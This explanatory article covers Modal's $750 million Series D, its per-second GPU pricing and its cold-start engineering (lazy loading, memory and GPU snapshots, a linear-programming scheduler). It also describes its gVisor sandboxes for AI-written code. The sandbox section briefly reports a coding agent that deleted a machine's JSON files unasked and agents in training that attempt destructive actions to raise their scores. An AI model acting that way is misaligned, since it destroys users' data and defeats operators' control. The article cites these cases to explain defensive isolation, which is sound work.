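# Modal's $750 million funding round at a $15.75 billion valuation, October 2026

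## What Modal sells and what was announced

On 14 October 2026 Modal, a New York company that rents computing power to firms building with artificial intelligence, announced that it had raised $750 million from investors. Colliander reported in *Ex-Spotify-svensken* (2026) that the deal valued the company at $15.75 billion, including the new money. Modal's chief executive, Erik Bernhardsson, wrote in *Modal crosses $1B in Annualized Run Rate and raises $750M Series D* (2026) that its annualized run rate was more than $1 billion. An annualized run rate is the revenue of a recent short period, usually a month, scaled up to a year.

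Modal was founded in 2021. Its founders are Bernhardsson, a former Spotify engineer, and Akshat Bubna, now its chief technology officer, and it has more than 200 staff in New York, San Francisco and Stockholm, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*. It sells time on other companies' machines, plus software that lets customers get and release those machines quickly.

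### From the chip maker to the application

Nvidia designs every GPU on Modal's price list. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many simple calculations at once. GPUs were originally made to draw images, but developers now train and run most AI models on them.

Cloud providers buy these chips in bulk, house them in data centers and rent them out. Modal rents from more than 20 providers, and if one has technical trouble, customers' work can continue at the others, Deutscher reported in *AI cloud startup Modal raises $750M at $15.75B valuation* (2026). The suppliers include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Oracle, according to *Modal Labs*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra.

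Modal's own layer is software that lets it treat machines from all its suppliers as one pool. Modal wrote the file system, the scheduler and the system for running containers. A container is a program packaged with all its files, which runs in isolation on a shared machine. The scheduler picks which machine runs which container. Customers such as the delivery company DoorDash and Runway, which generates video, use Modal to build applications for other people.

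### One request, and the bill for it

Suppose a developer has written a function in the programming language Python that turns a sentence into a picture. The function needs a GPU, and the developer's laptop doesn't have one powerful enough. As Modal's *GPU acceleration* explains, the developer adds one line above the function, `@app.function(gpu="H100")`, and lists the software packages the function needs in the same file. The H100 is an Nvidia chip.

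From then on, the developer can call the function from the laptop. RAPIDS's *Modal*, a guide from an open-source software project, describes how the call runs the function in a remote container that starts on demand and shuts down when nobody is using it. Before the container starts, the scheduler looks for a free H100. It can search more than 100 regions, according to Modal's *Cloud infrastructure designed for AI workloads*. The chosen machine starts the container, loads the image model into the GPU's memory, runs the function and sends back the picture. If a thousand calls arrive together, Modal starts more containers.

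A cold start is the time it takes for a new container to be ready after it is requested. Much of Modal's early engineering went into shortening this delay.

Modal's price page, *Pricing as magical as our product*, lists an H100 GPU at $0.001192 a second, or about $4.29 an hour. Modal charges separately for processor cores and memory. For a function that runs for 90 seconds with four cores and 16 GiB of memory, the GPU costs 10.7 cents, the cores about half a cent and the memory a third of a cent, for a total of 11.5 cents. According to Modal's *Billing*, the company sets no minimum running time and requires no reservation. The industry calls this serverless, meaning that the provider starts and stops the servers and the customer pays only for use.

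Those are base prices. Choosing a particular region raises the price to 1.15 to 1.75 times the base, and a guarantee that Modal won't interrupt a job to reclaim the machine triples it. Modal may run an H100 request on the newer H200 at no extra charge, and developers can list acceptable GPUs for Modal to try in order. Customers who are flexible about region and GPU give Modal's scheduler more machines to choose from.

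Modal's pricing page argues that its service can cost less than renting GPUs directly from a cloud. In its example, a customer whose demand peaks at 75 GPUs pays $5,400 a day to reserve all of them around the clock at $3 an hour each. If the customer uses 50 on average, Modal would charge $4,740 a day, or 12% less.

That calculation assumes $3.95 per GPU-hour, which matches the H100 rate on a different version of Modal's price list. At $4.29, the daily bill is about $5,150 and the saving shrinks to 5%. The two options cost the same when average use is about 70% of the peak. A customer with steadier demand would do better with the reservation, and Modal claims the advantage only for "spiky or unpredictable workloads".

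When a customer switches to Modal, Modal pays for the idle hours instead. Its profit therefore depends on utilization, the share of rented machine time that customers pay for. If Modal paid $3 an hour for an H100 (the figure in its sales example, not its actual cost), it would need 70% utilization at its $4.29 price just to cover the rent. At 90% utilization, it would take in $3.86 per rented hour and keep 86 cents. That is a gross margin of 22%, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, which here is mostly rented machines. So the business model depends on having many customers whose demand peaks at different times.

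### Inference, training and sandboxes

Modal groups its products into three lines. One is inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. Some of this work is live, as when a robot needs its next movement at once, and some can wait and run in batches. Modal's *Production inference from endpoint to engine* covers options from ready-made models, which customers call over the internet, to custom code on GPUs they choose. According to Bernhardsson, Jev, a product of the start-up TypeSafe AI, processed a trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) on Modal in its first three days.

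Training is the process of creating or changing a model. Modal's *Infrastructure for training* starts with data preparation, which a customer can spread over hundreds of containers. It then covers fine-tuning, in which a customer trains an existing model further on its own examples, using anything from one GPU to a cluster of linked machines.

A sandbox is an isolated, disposable environment for running code that nobody has vetted. Such code now comes mainly from AI agents, which are models that write a program, run it, read the result and decide what to do next. In an example in Modal's *Trusted infrastructure for untrusted agents*, an agent writes code to calculate the first 20 Fibonacci numbers. A sandbox runs the code with a 30-second limit, the agent gets the result, and the sandbox is discarded.

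Most of this work needs no GPU. Modal charges for sandboxes by core and memory, at three times its base rates. It bills each second for what the customer requested or what the code used, whichever is higher. A sandbox that averages half a core and 1 GiB for ten minutes costs about 1.6 cents. Sandboxes have a revenue run rate of $300 million, according to Stanciuc, or roughly 30% of Modal's total.

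Reinforcement learning on programming tasks uses all three product lines. The model tries a task many times, and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. GPUs first run the model to produce the attempts, which is inference. Each attempt then runs in its own sandbox. In Modal's sample code, an attempt scores 1 if the program runs without an error and 0 if it fails. Another set of GPUs uses the scores to update the model, and the cycle starts again.

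Customers have to keep sandbox and GPU capacity in balance. Modal (2026) warned its users in June that having too few sandboxes ready leaves expensive GPUs idle, while having too many means paying for unused environments. This gives customers a reason to buy the cheap sandboxes and the expensive GPUs from the same supplier.

### Selling seconds and selling tokens

Modal mainly sells machine time, while Fireworks AI, a rival, emphasizes pricing by the token. Fireworks charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, a large model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot has made public.

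Whether a customer buys GPU seconds or tokens determines who pays for wasted GPU time. A customer that buys GPU seconds pays the same whether the chip is serving one user or fifty, but it keeps the savings if its engineers get twice as many tokens from each second. When a customer buys tokens, the seller is responsible for keeping the chips busy and gets the savings from doing so.

The two companies' offerings overlap. Fireworks also rents GPUs by the second, at rates equivalent to $8 an hour for an H100 and $15 for a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips. Modal's list prices for the same chips are $4.29 and $8.99 an hour. The prices are not directly comparable, because Fireworks does not charge for start-up time and Modal charges extra for CPU cores and memory. Fireworks tells customers that a busy deployment usually costs less per token when they pay by the second.

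Modal moved in the opposite direction in 2026. In June, *Introducing Modal Auto Endpoints* (Frye, Navani and colleagues, 2026) presented a way to set up a public model with one command. An endpoint is an internet address to which an application sends its requests. With Auto Endpoints, the customer gets its own capacity and still pays for compute. That summer Modal also began selling Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, by the token, and did the same with Kimi K3 on the day of its release. Modal's *Endpoints* now distinguishes shared endpoints, billed per token, from dedicated ones, billed for compute. Modal also calls the shared endpoints Model APIs, and it runs the model and manages the capacity for them (*Model APIs*), much as Fireworks does.

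Modal charges the same price per token for Kimi K3 as Fireworks does. In an example from Modal, a live session with a coding agent sends 3 million tokens to the model and gets 75,000 back. Modal charges a tenth of the normal input price for the 95% of the input that repeats text it has already processed, which brings the session's total cost to $2.43.

Modal spread Kimi K3 across groups of eight B300 chips in its own development work. Eight B300s cost about $72 an hour at list price, roughly as much as 30 of those sessions. A customer running two or three sessions an hour would spend much less by buying tokens. One running a hundred might save money by renting the chips, if they can handle the load.

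### How a funding round works

A start-up that needs more money than its customers bring in can sell new shares to investors, and each such sale is called a round. After an early "seed" round, rounds are usually lettered in order, regardless of size. In *Announcing our $87M Series B*, Bubna (2025) reported Modal's second lettered round in September 2025. Modal (2026) followed with a Series C in May, and the October round was the Series D. A lead investor negotiates the price and often buys the largest part of the round, and others join on the same terms. Two firms led the Series C, and the venture firm Accel led the Series D.

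Larkspur, an invented company, has 8 million shares, and an investor agrees to lead a $20 million round at $10 a share. That price values the existing shares at $80 million, which is the pre-money valuation. Larkspur issues 2 million new shares, which brings the total to 10 million and the post-money valuation to $100 million. The new investors own 20%. Larkspur has $20 million more in the bank, and the other $80 million of the valuation comes from applying the $10 price to the existing shares, which nobody sold.

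Sometimes a company sells a round in parts, or tranches, at different prices. Say Larkspur's lead investor puts in the first $10 million at $8 a share, and others then put in $10 million at $10. The company now has 10.25 million shares, so its headline valuation at the higher price is $102.5 million. But the investors paid $8.89 a share on average, and at that price the company is worth about $91 million. Readers can't tell from the headline valuation alone whether a round was sold at more than one price.

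Run rate also needs care, because a growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue for the past year. Larkspur's revenue was $100,000 in January and rose by $100,000 each month, reaching $1.2 million in December. Multiplying December's revenue by twelve gives a run rate of $14.4 million, but actual revenue for the year was $7.8 million. At the simple $100 million valuation, the revenue multiple (valuation divided by revenue) is about 7 on the run rate and 13 on the year's revenue. The faster a company grows, the wider this gap becomes. A run rate also assumes that customers who pay by the second will keep buying as much as they did in the latest month.

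Modal's post-money valuation of $15.75 billion includes the $750 million raised, so its pre-money valuation was $15 billion. If Modal sold only new shares, all at the same price, the buyers received a little under 5% of the company. The valuation is nearly 16 times the run rate. The multiple on actual revenue must be much higher, because Modal's annualized revenue had only just passed $300 million in May. Revenue over the twelve months before the announcement was therefore well under $1 billion, so Stanciuc's report that Modal "now earns more than $1 billion in revenue a year" overstates it.

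## 2021 to 2025: a container system built for fast starts

Erik Bernhardsson started Modal in January 2021. He had spent seven years at Spotify, where he built the music recommendation system, and six as chief technology officer of the online mortgage company Better.com. Akshat Bubna joined as co-founder that August, according to Gupta's (2025) profile of Modal for Contrary Research. The two had spoken only a few times before Bubna quit his job at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, and moved across the country. Bernhardsson told General Catalyst, one of Modal's investors, that he doesn't recommend choosing a co-founder this way (*AI Infra Obsessed With the Developer Experience*, 2026).

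At Spotify, Bernhardsson had written Luigi, a program that runs a company's data jobs in the right order. He first planned to build a better Luigi. He soon decided that he couldn't schedule jobs well without fixing how the code ran, as he recalled in Amplify Partners' *Solving Technical Problems To Help AI Teams Move Up The Stack* (2025).

Bernhardsson wanted to help data teams, the analysts and engineers who work with a company's data and build its machine-learning models. In *What I have been working on* (2022), he argued that the way to make engineers productive is to show them the result of a change quickly. On a laptop, a programmer edits the code and runs it again. In the cloud, the programmer had to build a container, upload it, start the job and download the logs, which took minutes at best and sometimes hours. Data teams also tended to need many machines for a short time, and some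 of their work needed GPUs. Bernhardsson aimed to get code from a laptop running in the cloud within a second.

Docker, the usual tool for packaging and running containers, was too slow for that, and so was Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Bernhardsson decided to replace both, and most of the investors and others he told about it thought he was nuts. He said in *Truly Serverless Infra for AI Engineers*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, that his first version was crude. He took runc, the small program that Docker uses to start a container, and pointed it at files on a network drive. Containers could then start in a second or two because they didn't have to download all their files first.

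### Eighteen months without revenue

The venture firm Amplify Partners led a $7 million seed round in early 2022, according to Sacra. Bernhardsson raised money without a solid prototype, Gupta reported. When Amplify announced its investment that February, he had recruited a team of four. Modal let in its first users that year, mostly people the founders knew. A year and a half after it started, Modal still had no revenue. Bernhardsson had paid for much of the early work himself and took no salary, and he told General Catalyst that he was "basically broke" when the market for start-ups worsened in 2022.

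Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture, changed that when its developers released it in August 2022 for anyone to download. Running it took a GPU, which Modal already offered. Bernhardsson put Modal's revenue at about $100 in September 2022, $1,000 in October, $5,000 in November and $30,000 in January 2023.

Replicate, a rival that runs public models for developers, also benefited from the release of Stable Diffusion, with a huge jump in traffic, according to Sequoia Capital's *Painting the Town AI*. But Stable Diffusion suited Modal's design unusually well. A user sends a short text prompt, a GPU does trillions of calculations, and a small picture comes back. Each request is independent of the last, so any free container can take it.

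Modal's first major customer, Mage, moved most of its traffic over in early 2023. Bernhardsson set an alarm to check on Mage's GPUs after 1 a.m. but kept waking up every hour anyway. He remembers monthly revenue going from almost nothing to $50,000 overnight, which doesn't quite match the $30,000 he gave for January. He was recalling these figures more than three years later, so they are probably accurate only to an order of magnitude.

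In October 2023 Modal ended its waitlist and opened to everyone. The same day, Modal (2023) announced a $16 million Series A led by Redpoint Ventures, which brought its total funding to $23 million. The announcement still described a product for data teams. Modal's customers included the newsletter platform Substack, which used hundreds of GPUs at once to transcribe podcasts. By May 2025 about 90% of Modal's usage came from running AI and machine-learning models, according to Gupta.

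Bernhardsson told General Catalyst that he had built the file system and the scheduler to give developers quick feedback, and that they turned out to be good for live inference too. Fast starts help with inference because customers need fewer spare machines. Suppose a chatbot needs ten more GPUs every minute during a rush. If a new GPU takes 30 minutes to get ready, the chatbot's owner must keep 300 spares running or make users wait, but if it takes one minute, ten spares are enough.

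### The four parts of a cold start

*How we achieved truly serverless GPUs* (Frye, Belotti and Bubna, 2026) divides a cold start into four steps and estimates how long each takes on an ordinary cloud when the customer has no machine ready.

| Step | Time on an ordinary cloud | What Modal changed |
|---|---|---|
| Get a machine and check that it works | Minutes to tens of minutes | Keeps spare machines running |
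| Fetch the container's files | Minutes | Fetches files only when the program reads them |
| Start the program on the CPU | Tens of seconds | Restores a saved copy of the started program |
| Load the model and get the GPU ready | Minutes to tens of minutes | Restores a saved copy of the GPU's memory |

In their main example, starting an inference server takes about 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) on an ordinary cloud and about 50 seconds on Modal.

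### Spare machines, and how Modal chooses them

Modal always rents more GPUs than its customers are using. When a customer needs a new container, the scheduler puts it on an idle GPU at once, and Modal orders another machine in the background. Cloud providers take minutes to deliver a machine, but the customer no longer has to wait for it.

GPUs break down much more often than other computer parts, so Modal runs a short test when a machine starts and a more thorough one about once a week. It also installs the same operating system and GPU drivers on machines from every cloud and tests each new version automatically before using it.

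A single company could keep its own spare GPUs, but Modal can share one set among customers whose demand peaks at different times. Some GPUs still sit idle. In the 2025 talk *Recycling the World Computer*, Cowen, Mancuso and Mobin of Modal explained why this will always happen and proposed training models on the idle GPUs, using software that can keep running when a machine is taken away.

Modal has to decide which machines to rent, and from whom. Weld and Sharif (2025), in *Linear Programming for Fun and Profit*, described how it does this with linear programming, a method for finding the cheapest (or otherwise best) solution that satisfies a set of limits. In their simplest version there is one kind of GPU, one region, and eight GPUs in every machine:

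```
minimize     c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

subject to   8 × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) ≥ R + B
             0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ Lᵢ    for each offer i
```

Here xᵢ is the number of machines Modal takes from offer i, and cᵢ is the hourly price of one machine. R is the number of GPUs customers are asking for, and B is the number of spare GPUs Modal wants. Lᵢ is the most machines the provider can supply. The first line is the hourly bill. The second requires enough GPUs for the customers and the spares, and the third limits each order to what the provider can supply.

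Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers need 72 GPUs and Modal wants 8 spares, which makes 80 GPUs, or ten machines. Cloud A has four machines at $20 an hour each, cloud B has five at $24 and cloud C has twenty at $30. The cheapest option is to rent all the machines from A and B and one from C, for $230 an hour. Without the spares, Modal would need only nine machines and pay $200 an hour. The spares add 15% to the bill, and customers can use at most 90% of the GPUs at any time.

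Sorting the offers by price would solve that example. Modal's real problem is harder because prices change by the minute, customers also need particular amounts of memory and processor time, and some limit the regions or GPUs they will accept. A job that needs no GPU can run on a GPU machine, but a job that needs one can't run on a machine without one.

Modal therefore feeds current prices and demand to GLOP, a free solver from Google. Some calculations took several minutes when they included every type of machine, so Modal first removes many types. This makes the answers slightly less accurate but cuts the time to a fraction of a second. Providers don't always have the machines they advertise, so when one turns down an order, Modal records the limit and uses it as Lᵢ the next time.

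In early 2025, for example, Modal could rent hundreds of H200 GPUs for 20% less than the going rate for the older and slower H100, and the solver selected them. Weld and Sharif estimated that such choices saved millions of dollars a year. They wrote that the main limit on how quickly Modal could grow its fleet was now the time cloud providers took to deliver machines.

### Fetching only the files a program reads

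Once a machine is available, it needs the container's files. Developers store these as an image, a complete copy of the file system the program expects, including the operating system's files, the programming language and all the libraries. Images for AI work are often several gigabytes.

Docker and Kubernetes normally fetch the whole image before they start anything. Modal (2024) explained in an engineering post that the download runs at about 2 GB a second, but the machine then unpacks the compressed files on a single processor core at around 80 MB a second. Unpacking an 8 GB image takes about a minute. Thompson, Mesard and colleagues (2026) found in *Seekable OCI* that fetching images makes up most of the start-up time on Kubernetes.

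Most of that work is unnecessary. An image may contain time zones and language settings for the whole world, which nearly all programs ignore. Modal's file system first loads only an index, which lists the files and where to find each one. The index is about 5 MB and loads in a tenth of a second or less. The container then starts right away, and Modal fetches a file's contents when the program opens it, a technique called lazy loading.

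A drawback is that the program now has to fetch each file separately. Lu (2024), in *How Modal speeds up container launches in the cloud*, calculated the delay for scikit-learn, a common Python library. Loading it takes about 4,000 file operations. If each one takes 2 milliseconds over a network, the program waits 8 seconds. A local solid-state drive takes about 0.1 milliseconds per operation, which would cut the wait to 0.4 seconds.

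Modal tries to have the files a program needs nearby before it starts. It looks for them first in the machine's memory, then on the local drive, then on a server in the same group of data centers, then in a regional store, and finally in the cloud's main storage, which takes about 200 milliseconds per request. A program that had to get all its files from main storage could take hours to start.

These caches (stores of recently or frequently used data) are effective because customers' images share many of the same files. Modal identifies each file by a code computed from its contents, not by its name or the image it came from. If a thousand customers use the same version of PyTorch, the most popular library for building AI models, a machine needs only one copy. Once the first customer's container has loaded that copy, the second customer's container starts faster.

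AWS Lambda, Amazon's serverless product, works in a similar way. An Amazon engineer reported that less than 5% of the data is unique in about 75% of Lambda's container images (Brooker, 2023). Lambda splits images into 512 KB blocks, whereas Modal works with whole files. Modal's engineers have said they learned from Lambda, which lacked GPUs.

Modal then spent years refining the details. Linux normally reads 128 KB ahead of what a program has asked for, which is too little when the data is far away. Modal raised this to 32 MB. It once tried 1 GB, which caused disastrous delays for customers. Changes like these increased the speed of reading a large file from 0.8 GB to 2.5 GB a second. Lazy loading and caching together cut about a minute from a start, according to Frye and colleagues. That is nearly the whole wait for a small program, but a language model still needs several more minutes.

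### Saving a program that has already started

Once its files are available, the program still has to initialize. Loading PyTorch alone takes 26,000 requests to the operating system, mostly one after another, and every new container repeats them with the same result.

A snapshot avoids the repetition. Modal starts the program once, freezes it just before it would accept its first request, and saves its full state, including the contents of its memory, its open files and the point it has reached in the code. New containers load that state and continue from there. This replaces thousands of small file operations with roughly one large read, usually between 100 MB and 10 GB. The container can resume before all the data has arrived because the parts the program is waiting for are loaded first.

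Modal's choice of container software made this easier. Modal wrote its own software to prepare and launch containers, but the program inside each container runs on gVisor, an open-source project from Google. gVisor sits between the program and the machine's operating system and does much of the operating system's job. Modal chose it for security, since customers run code that Modal can't trust. But gVisor also manages the program's files and memory, so it has most of the information that a snapshot needs.

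Modal introduced these snapshots in January 2025. Belotti (2025) reported in *Memory Snapshots* that they generally made starts about 2.5 times as fast. A program that only loads PyTorch went from about 5 seconds to 1, and a Stable Diffusion program went from 13 seconds to 3.5.

These first snapshots covered only the computer's main memory, not the GPU's separate memory, where a language model's slowest preparation happens. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, compile the model's code for the particular chip and record long sequences of GPU operations to replay quickly later. This can take minutes, although the result is small. Until mid-2025, each new container on Modal had to repeat it.

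Nvidia then updated its drivers so that they could save the contents of GPU memory, and Modal built on this feature. *GPU Memory Snapshots* (Capelo and Weld, 2025) describes the steps. Modal first blocks new work on the GPU and waits for the current work to finish. The driver copies the GPU's memory into the computer's main memory and releases the GPU. Modal can then take an ordinary snapshot, which includes the GPU's contents. To start a new container, Modal restores the main memory, and the driver copies the GPU's part back to the GPU.

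From February to April 2026, Modal started about 15 million containers from snapshots that included GPU memory and another 35 million from the simpler kind. Reducto, a customer that extracts data from documents, sometimes receives a company's entire archive and has to process it within tens of minutes on hundreds or thousands of GPUs. GPU snapshots cut its cold starts from about 70 seconds to 12.

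### Adding up the seconds

An invented example shows how much each technique contributes. A machine is ready and can read 1 GB a second from storage. The image is 10 GB, but the program reads only 500 MB of it. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are another 15 GB. Without snapshots, starting the program takes 10 seconds and preparing the GPU takes 60. Snapshots make both ten times as fast.

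| | Whole image first | Lazy loading | Lazy loading and snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the image | 10 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Start the program | 10 s | 10 s | 1 s |
| Load the weights | 15 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Prepare the GPU | 60 s | 60 s | 6 s |
| Total | 95 s | 85.5 s | 22.5 s |

Lazy loading makes the first step twenty times as fast, but the total start time falls by only 10%. With snapshots, the start is about four times as fast as before, and loading the weights takes two thirds of that time. The program needs all of its weights, so Modal can't skip loading any of them.

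Loading 150 GB of model weights takes 150 seconds in every column, so the total would fall by less than a third, from 230 seconds to 157.5. Larger models gain less from these improvements unless storage gets faster too.

Modal loads model weights at a few gigabytes a second. Frye and colleagues estimated that a dedicated server in the same data center area could more than triple that speed, and that special network hardware could increase it more than tenfold. Both are expensive and hard to run across many clouds. Modal was still working on them in May 2026.

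### What snapshots can't do

Large models also don't fit on one GPU, and GPU snapshots generally don't work for programs that use several. The GPUs constantly exchange messages, and when one pauses for a snapshot, the others often get stuck waiting for it. Customers therefore mostly use GPU snapshots for models of up to a few tens of gigabytes, such as those that transcribe speech, generate voices or read documents. Kimi K3, which Modal spread over eight GPUs, is well above that range.

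Modal's customer guide, *Memory Snapshots*, still labeled the GPU version an early test feature in June 2026. Most programs need some changes before GPU snapshots work well. vLLM, for example, sets aside gigabytes of GPU memory for the conversations it will handle. This memory is empty at first, so it is quicker to release it before the snapshot and allocate it again afterwards than to save and reload it. If a program spends most of its start-up time loading weights, a snapshot may even make start-up slower.

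Renting from many clouds complicates the use of snapshots. A snapshot may contain instructions that only some processors support, and a program restored on the wrong machine could crash. Modal therefore keeps several snapshots of each program, about six for one that uses only CPUs and two or three for one that needs a particular GPU. It also has to make new snapshots when the customer changes the code or when Modal updates its own software, so the first few starts of a new version are slower.

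Starting several containers from the same snapshot can also make programs misbehave. If a program generates a random ID for itself before the snapshot, every container started from that snapshot has the same ID. Connections to other computers don't survive a restore, so the program has to reopen them. When a restore fails, Modal falls back to a normal start, so the customer still gets an answer but waits longer.

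### The hundredfold claim

When it announced its Series C in May 2026, Modal wrote that GPU snapshots had improved cold starts "by 100x", but it didn't name a model or give a baseline. Modal's engineers have published a fair number of measurements, none of which show an improvement close to 100x.

| Program | Before | After | Speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading PyTorch (CPU snapshot) | about 5 s | 1.05 s | 4.8 times | Belotti |
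| Stable Diffusion (CPU snapshot) | 13 s | 3.5 s | 3.7 times | Belotti |
| Parakeet, a speech model | 20 s | 2 s | 10 times | Capelo and Weld |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B on vLLM | 45 s | 5 s | 9 times | Capelo and Weld |
| Qwen 3 0.6B on vLLM | 95.7 s | 13.8 s | 6.9 times | Frye and colleagues |
| Qwen 3 0.6B on SGLang | 83.7 s | 17.5 s | 4.8 times | Frye and colleagues |

Capelo and Weld's figures are their fastest recorded starts. Frye and colleagues' figures are a better guide to what a customer can expect, because they are averages from a test with more than ten thousand cold starts. Both Qwen models are tiny by current standards, with weights of about 1 GB, so these tests leave out most of the time a larger model would spend loading. Modal's customer guide gives the usual speedup as 3 to 10 times.

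A hundredfold improvement is about ten times too high as a general description of GPU snapshots. It is possible in principle, because if a program spends ten minutes preparing something small, a snapshot could restore the result in six seconds. Modal may have a customer with such a program.

All four changes together cut startup time from 2,000 seconds to 50, a 40-fold improvement. Snapshots account for the last part, from 300 seconds to 50, and lazy loading saves about a minute. Most of the reduction, more than 25 minutes, comes from Modal paying to keep idle GPUs ready. A customer who already keeps some running would see a much smaller improvement.

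The comparison also depends on how slow the other cloud is. In a Hacker News discussion of the post, one developer described a cold start of about nine minutes on Amazon SageMaker, a service for running models, with six of those minutes spent getting a machine. Modal's Charles Frye, posting as charles_irl, estimated that the same program would start on Modal in about ten seconds, allowing one second for each gigabyte of weights and a few more for the container and the snapshot. That would be more than 50 times as fast, but nobody in the discussion had tested it.

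Competitors can use many of the same techniques. gVisor and GLOP are free, and the ability to save the contents of GPU memory comes from Nvidia's drivers. Nvidia now offers its own snapshot tool for Kubernetes, the system that Bernhardsson set out to replace. The tool is in limited preview and supports only vLLM so far. It cuts startup time from about a minute to about 10 seconds, roughly what Modal gets from its own snapshots.

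## 2023 to early 2026: sandboxes for code written by AI

In 2023 Modal began to see customers run code written by AI models in its containers. An agent needs a computer to work on because it runs the programs it writes, whereas a chatbot can leave that to the user.

Running AI-written code on the user's own machine is risky. Liu and Frye's *Build an AI coding platform that scales to millions of monthly sessions* reproduces a 2024 conference slide about a coding agent that reportedly deleted every JSON file (a common format for data and settings) on a machine without being asked. The risk grows when a company runs agents for thousands of users on shared machines, because one user's agent could read or destroy another user's files.

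A sandbox limits the damage to one disposable container. It also has to be easy to reset. If an agent installs a library or edits a test, the next attempt at the same task should start without those changes so that the two attempts can be compared. A sandbox should contain no passwords or access keys by default, since any code that runs in it could find and use them. Agents in training need these limits most. According to Amplify Partners, sandbox logs routinely show them attempting destructive actions, because they try anything that might raise their score.

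### The weekend version

Akshat Bubna built the first version of Modal's sandboxes in a weekend. He could do it that quickly because Modal already had fast container starts, a file system, a scheduler and a security layer. Most of the remaining work was deciding which commands to give developers.

Developers describe a function, Modal's original product, in advance and never deal with a particular container. A sandbox is a particular container that another program creates and controls while it is running. This suits agents, since nobody knows beforehand which commands an agent will want to run, or even which software it will need. In Python, the basic steps look like this:

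```
sb = modal.Sandbox.create(app=my_app, timeout=600)
p = sb.exec("python", "-c", code_from_the_model)
print(p.stdout.read())
sb.terminate()
```

The first line starts a sandbox with a ten-minute limit. The second runs the model's code in it, the third reads what the code printed, and the last shuts the sandbox down. An agent would usually repeat the middle two lines many times. Modal's developer guide *Sandboxes* gives a default limit of five minutes and a maximum of 24 hours.

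Sandboxes also have fewer permissions than functions by default. A function can call the customer's other functions and read the passwords the customer has stored with Modal, but a sandbox can do neither unless the customer allows it. Sandboxes also accept no incoming connections by default.

By default, a sandbox can make outgoing connections to any public internet address, according to Modal's *Networking and security*, so an agent working on a company's private code could send that code anywhere. Customers can block all outgoing traffic or allow only certain addresses, and in mid-2026 Modal added a way to list permitted websites by name. This filter checks only the site's name, not the page or the content, so an agent with access to GitHub can reach any project there.

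Some agents also need a key, for example to use a paid service. Docker keeps such keys outside its sandboxes. A program on the host machine adds the key to each outgoing request, so the agent can use the key but can't read it.

### How gVisor contains a program

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or send data over a network. The kernel controls the hardware and every program on the machine. Each request a program makes to it is called a system call.

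Programs in ordinary containers all make system calls to the same kernel. The container restricts what each program can see, but a program that exploits a bug in the kernel may take over the whole machine, including other customers' containers. gVisor puts a second kernel in between. If the model's code asks to open a file, for example, the request goes through these steps:

1. The program makes a normal system call.
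2. gVisor intercepts the call before the machine's kernel can act on it.
3. The call goes to the Sentry, gVisor's own kernel. The Sentry reimplements much of Linux but runs as an ordinary program with very few permissions, and each sandbox has its own.
4. The Sentry handles the call itself if it can. For a file outside the sandbox, it asks a helper program called the Gofer, which opens only the files that the sandbox may use.
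5. The Sentry returns the result to the program.

An attacker would have to break the Sentry and then the Linux kernel to escape, and the two share no code, according to gVisor's introduction to security. The Sentry is also written in Go, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors.

A virtual machine provides even stronger separation because it has its own complete Linux kernel and the processor's hardware isolates it from other virtual machines. But it has to boot that kernel and usually reserves a fixed amount of memory, whereas gVisor takes and releases memory as the program needs it. Start-up time has become less of a disadvantage. E2B, a Modal rival, uses small virtual machines that boot in under 200 milliseconds, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

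Modal had another reason to prefer gVisor. Many of the machines it rents are themselves virtual, and running virtual machines inside them takes special support from the cloud provider. gVisor doesn't need that support. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) announced a faster method of intercepting system calls that works well inside a virtual machine. Modal's first sandboxes came out the same year.

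gVisor doesn't slow down pure calculation, because the processor runs the program's instructions directly. gVisor's *Performance Guide* lists the costs: each sandbox needs some extra memory, and system calls take longer. Programs that open many small files or exchange many short network messages suffer most. Coding agents do a lot of both when they search through a project or install packages.

gVisor also lacks some Linux features. An agent running Docker inside its sandbox, for example, needs a full Linux kernel. Around June 2026, Modal began testing sandboxes that run in virtual machines for such cases, according to its *Product updates*. Sandboxes with GPUs still have to use gVisor.

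Amazon trains coding agents with less protection, in plain containers that share a kernel. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in detail and doesn't claim that it would protect one container from malicious code in another. Amazon was running code from its own models on its own cluster, while Modal runs code from unrelated customers on the same machine.

### Saving an agent's work

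A user may leave a coding session for hours and then ask for one more change. Keeping the sandbox running costs money, but shutting it down would lose the agent's work. Modal therefore lets customers save a sandbox in several ways, which its *Snapshots* describes. Volumes are separate storage that several sandboxes can share.

| | What it contains | How long it lasts | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
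| File system snapshot | All files on the sandbox's own disk | 30 days by default | Resuming a session the next day |
| Directory snapshot | One folder | 30 days by default | Moving a project to a sandbox with newer software |
| Memory snapshot | Files and running programs | 7 days | Continuing a program where it stopped |
| Volume | Shared files | Independent of any sandbox | Data that many agents use |

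File system snapshots take up little space because Modal stores only the changes from the original image. Customers can also start many sandboxes from one snapshot. Suppose an agent spends ten minutes installing a project's software and then tries 20 fixes, each in its own sandbox. Starting all 20 from a snapshot with the software already in place saves more than three hours of repeated installation.

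Memory snapshots are of limited use to agents. They are still experimental, and taking one shuts down the sandbox. Modal can restore a snapshot only on the same type of machine, so the customer may have to wait for one to become available. Programs started with `exec`, the command in the example above, don't restore properly, and agents start most of their programs that way.

Snapshots don't include volumes. If an agent restores yesterday's sandbox, it gets the old files but the current data in the shared volumes, and the two may not match.

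### Lovable and Ramp

Demand took about two years to develop. One of the first large customers was Lovable, whose users describe an app in words and have an AI model build it. Each session runs in its own sandbox, so an outage at Lovable's sandbox supplier would have taken the whole service offline.

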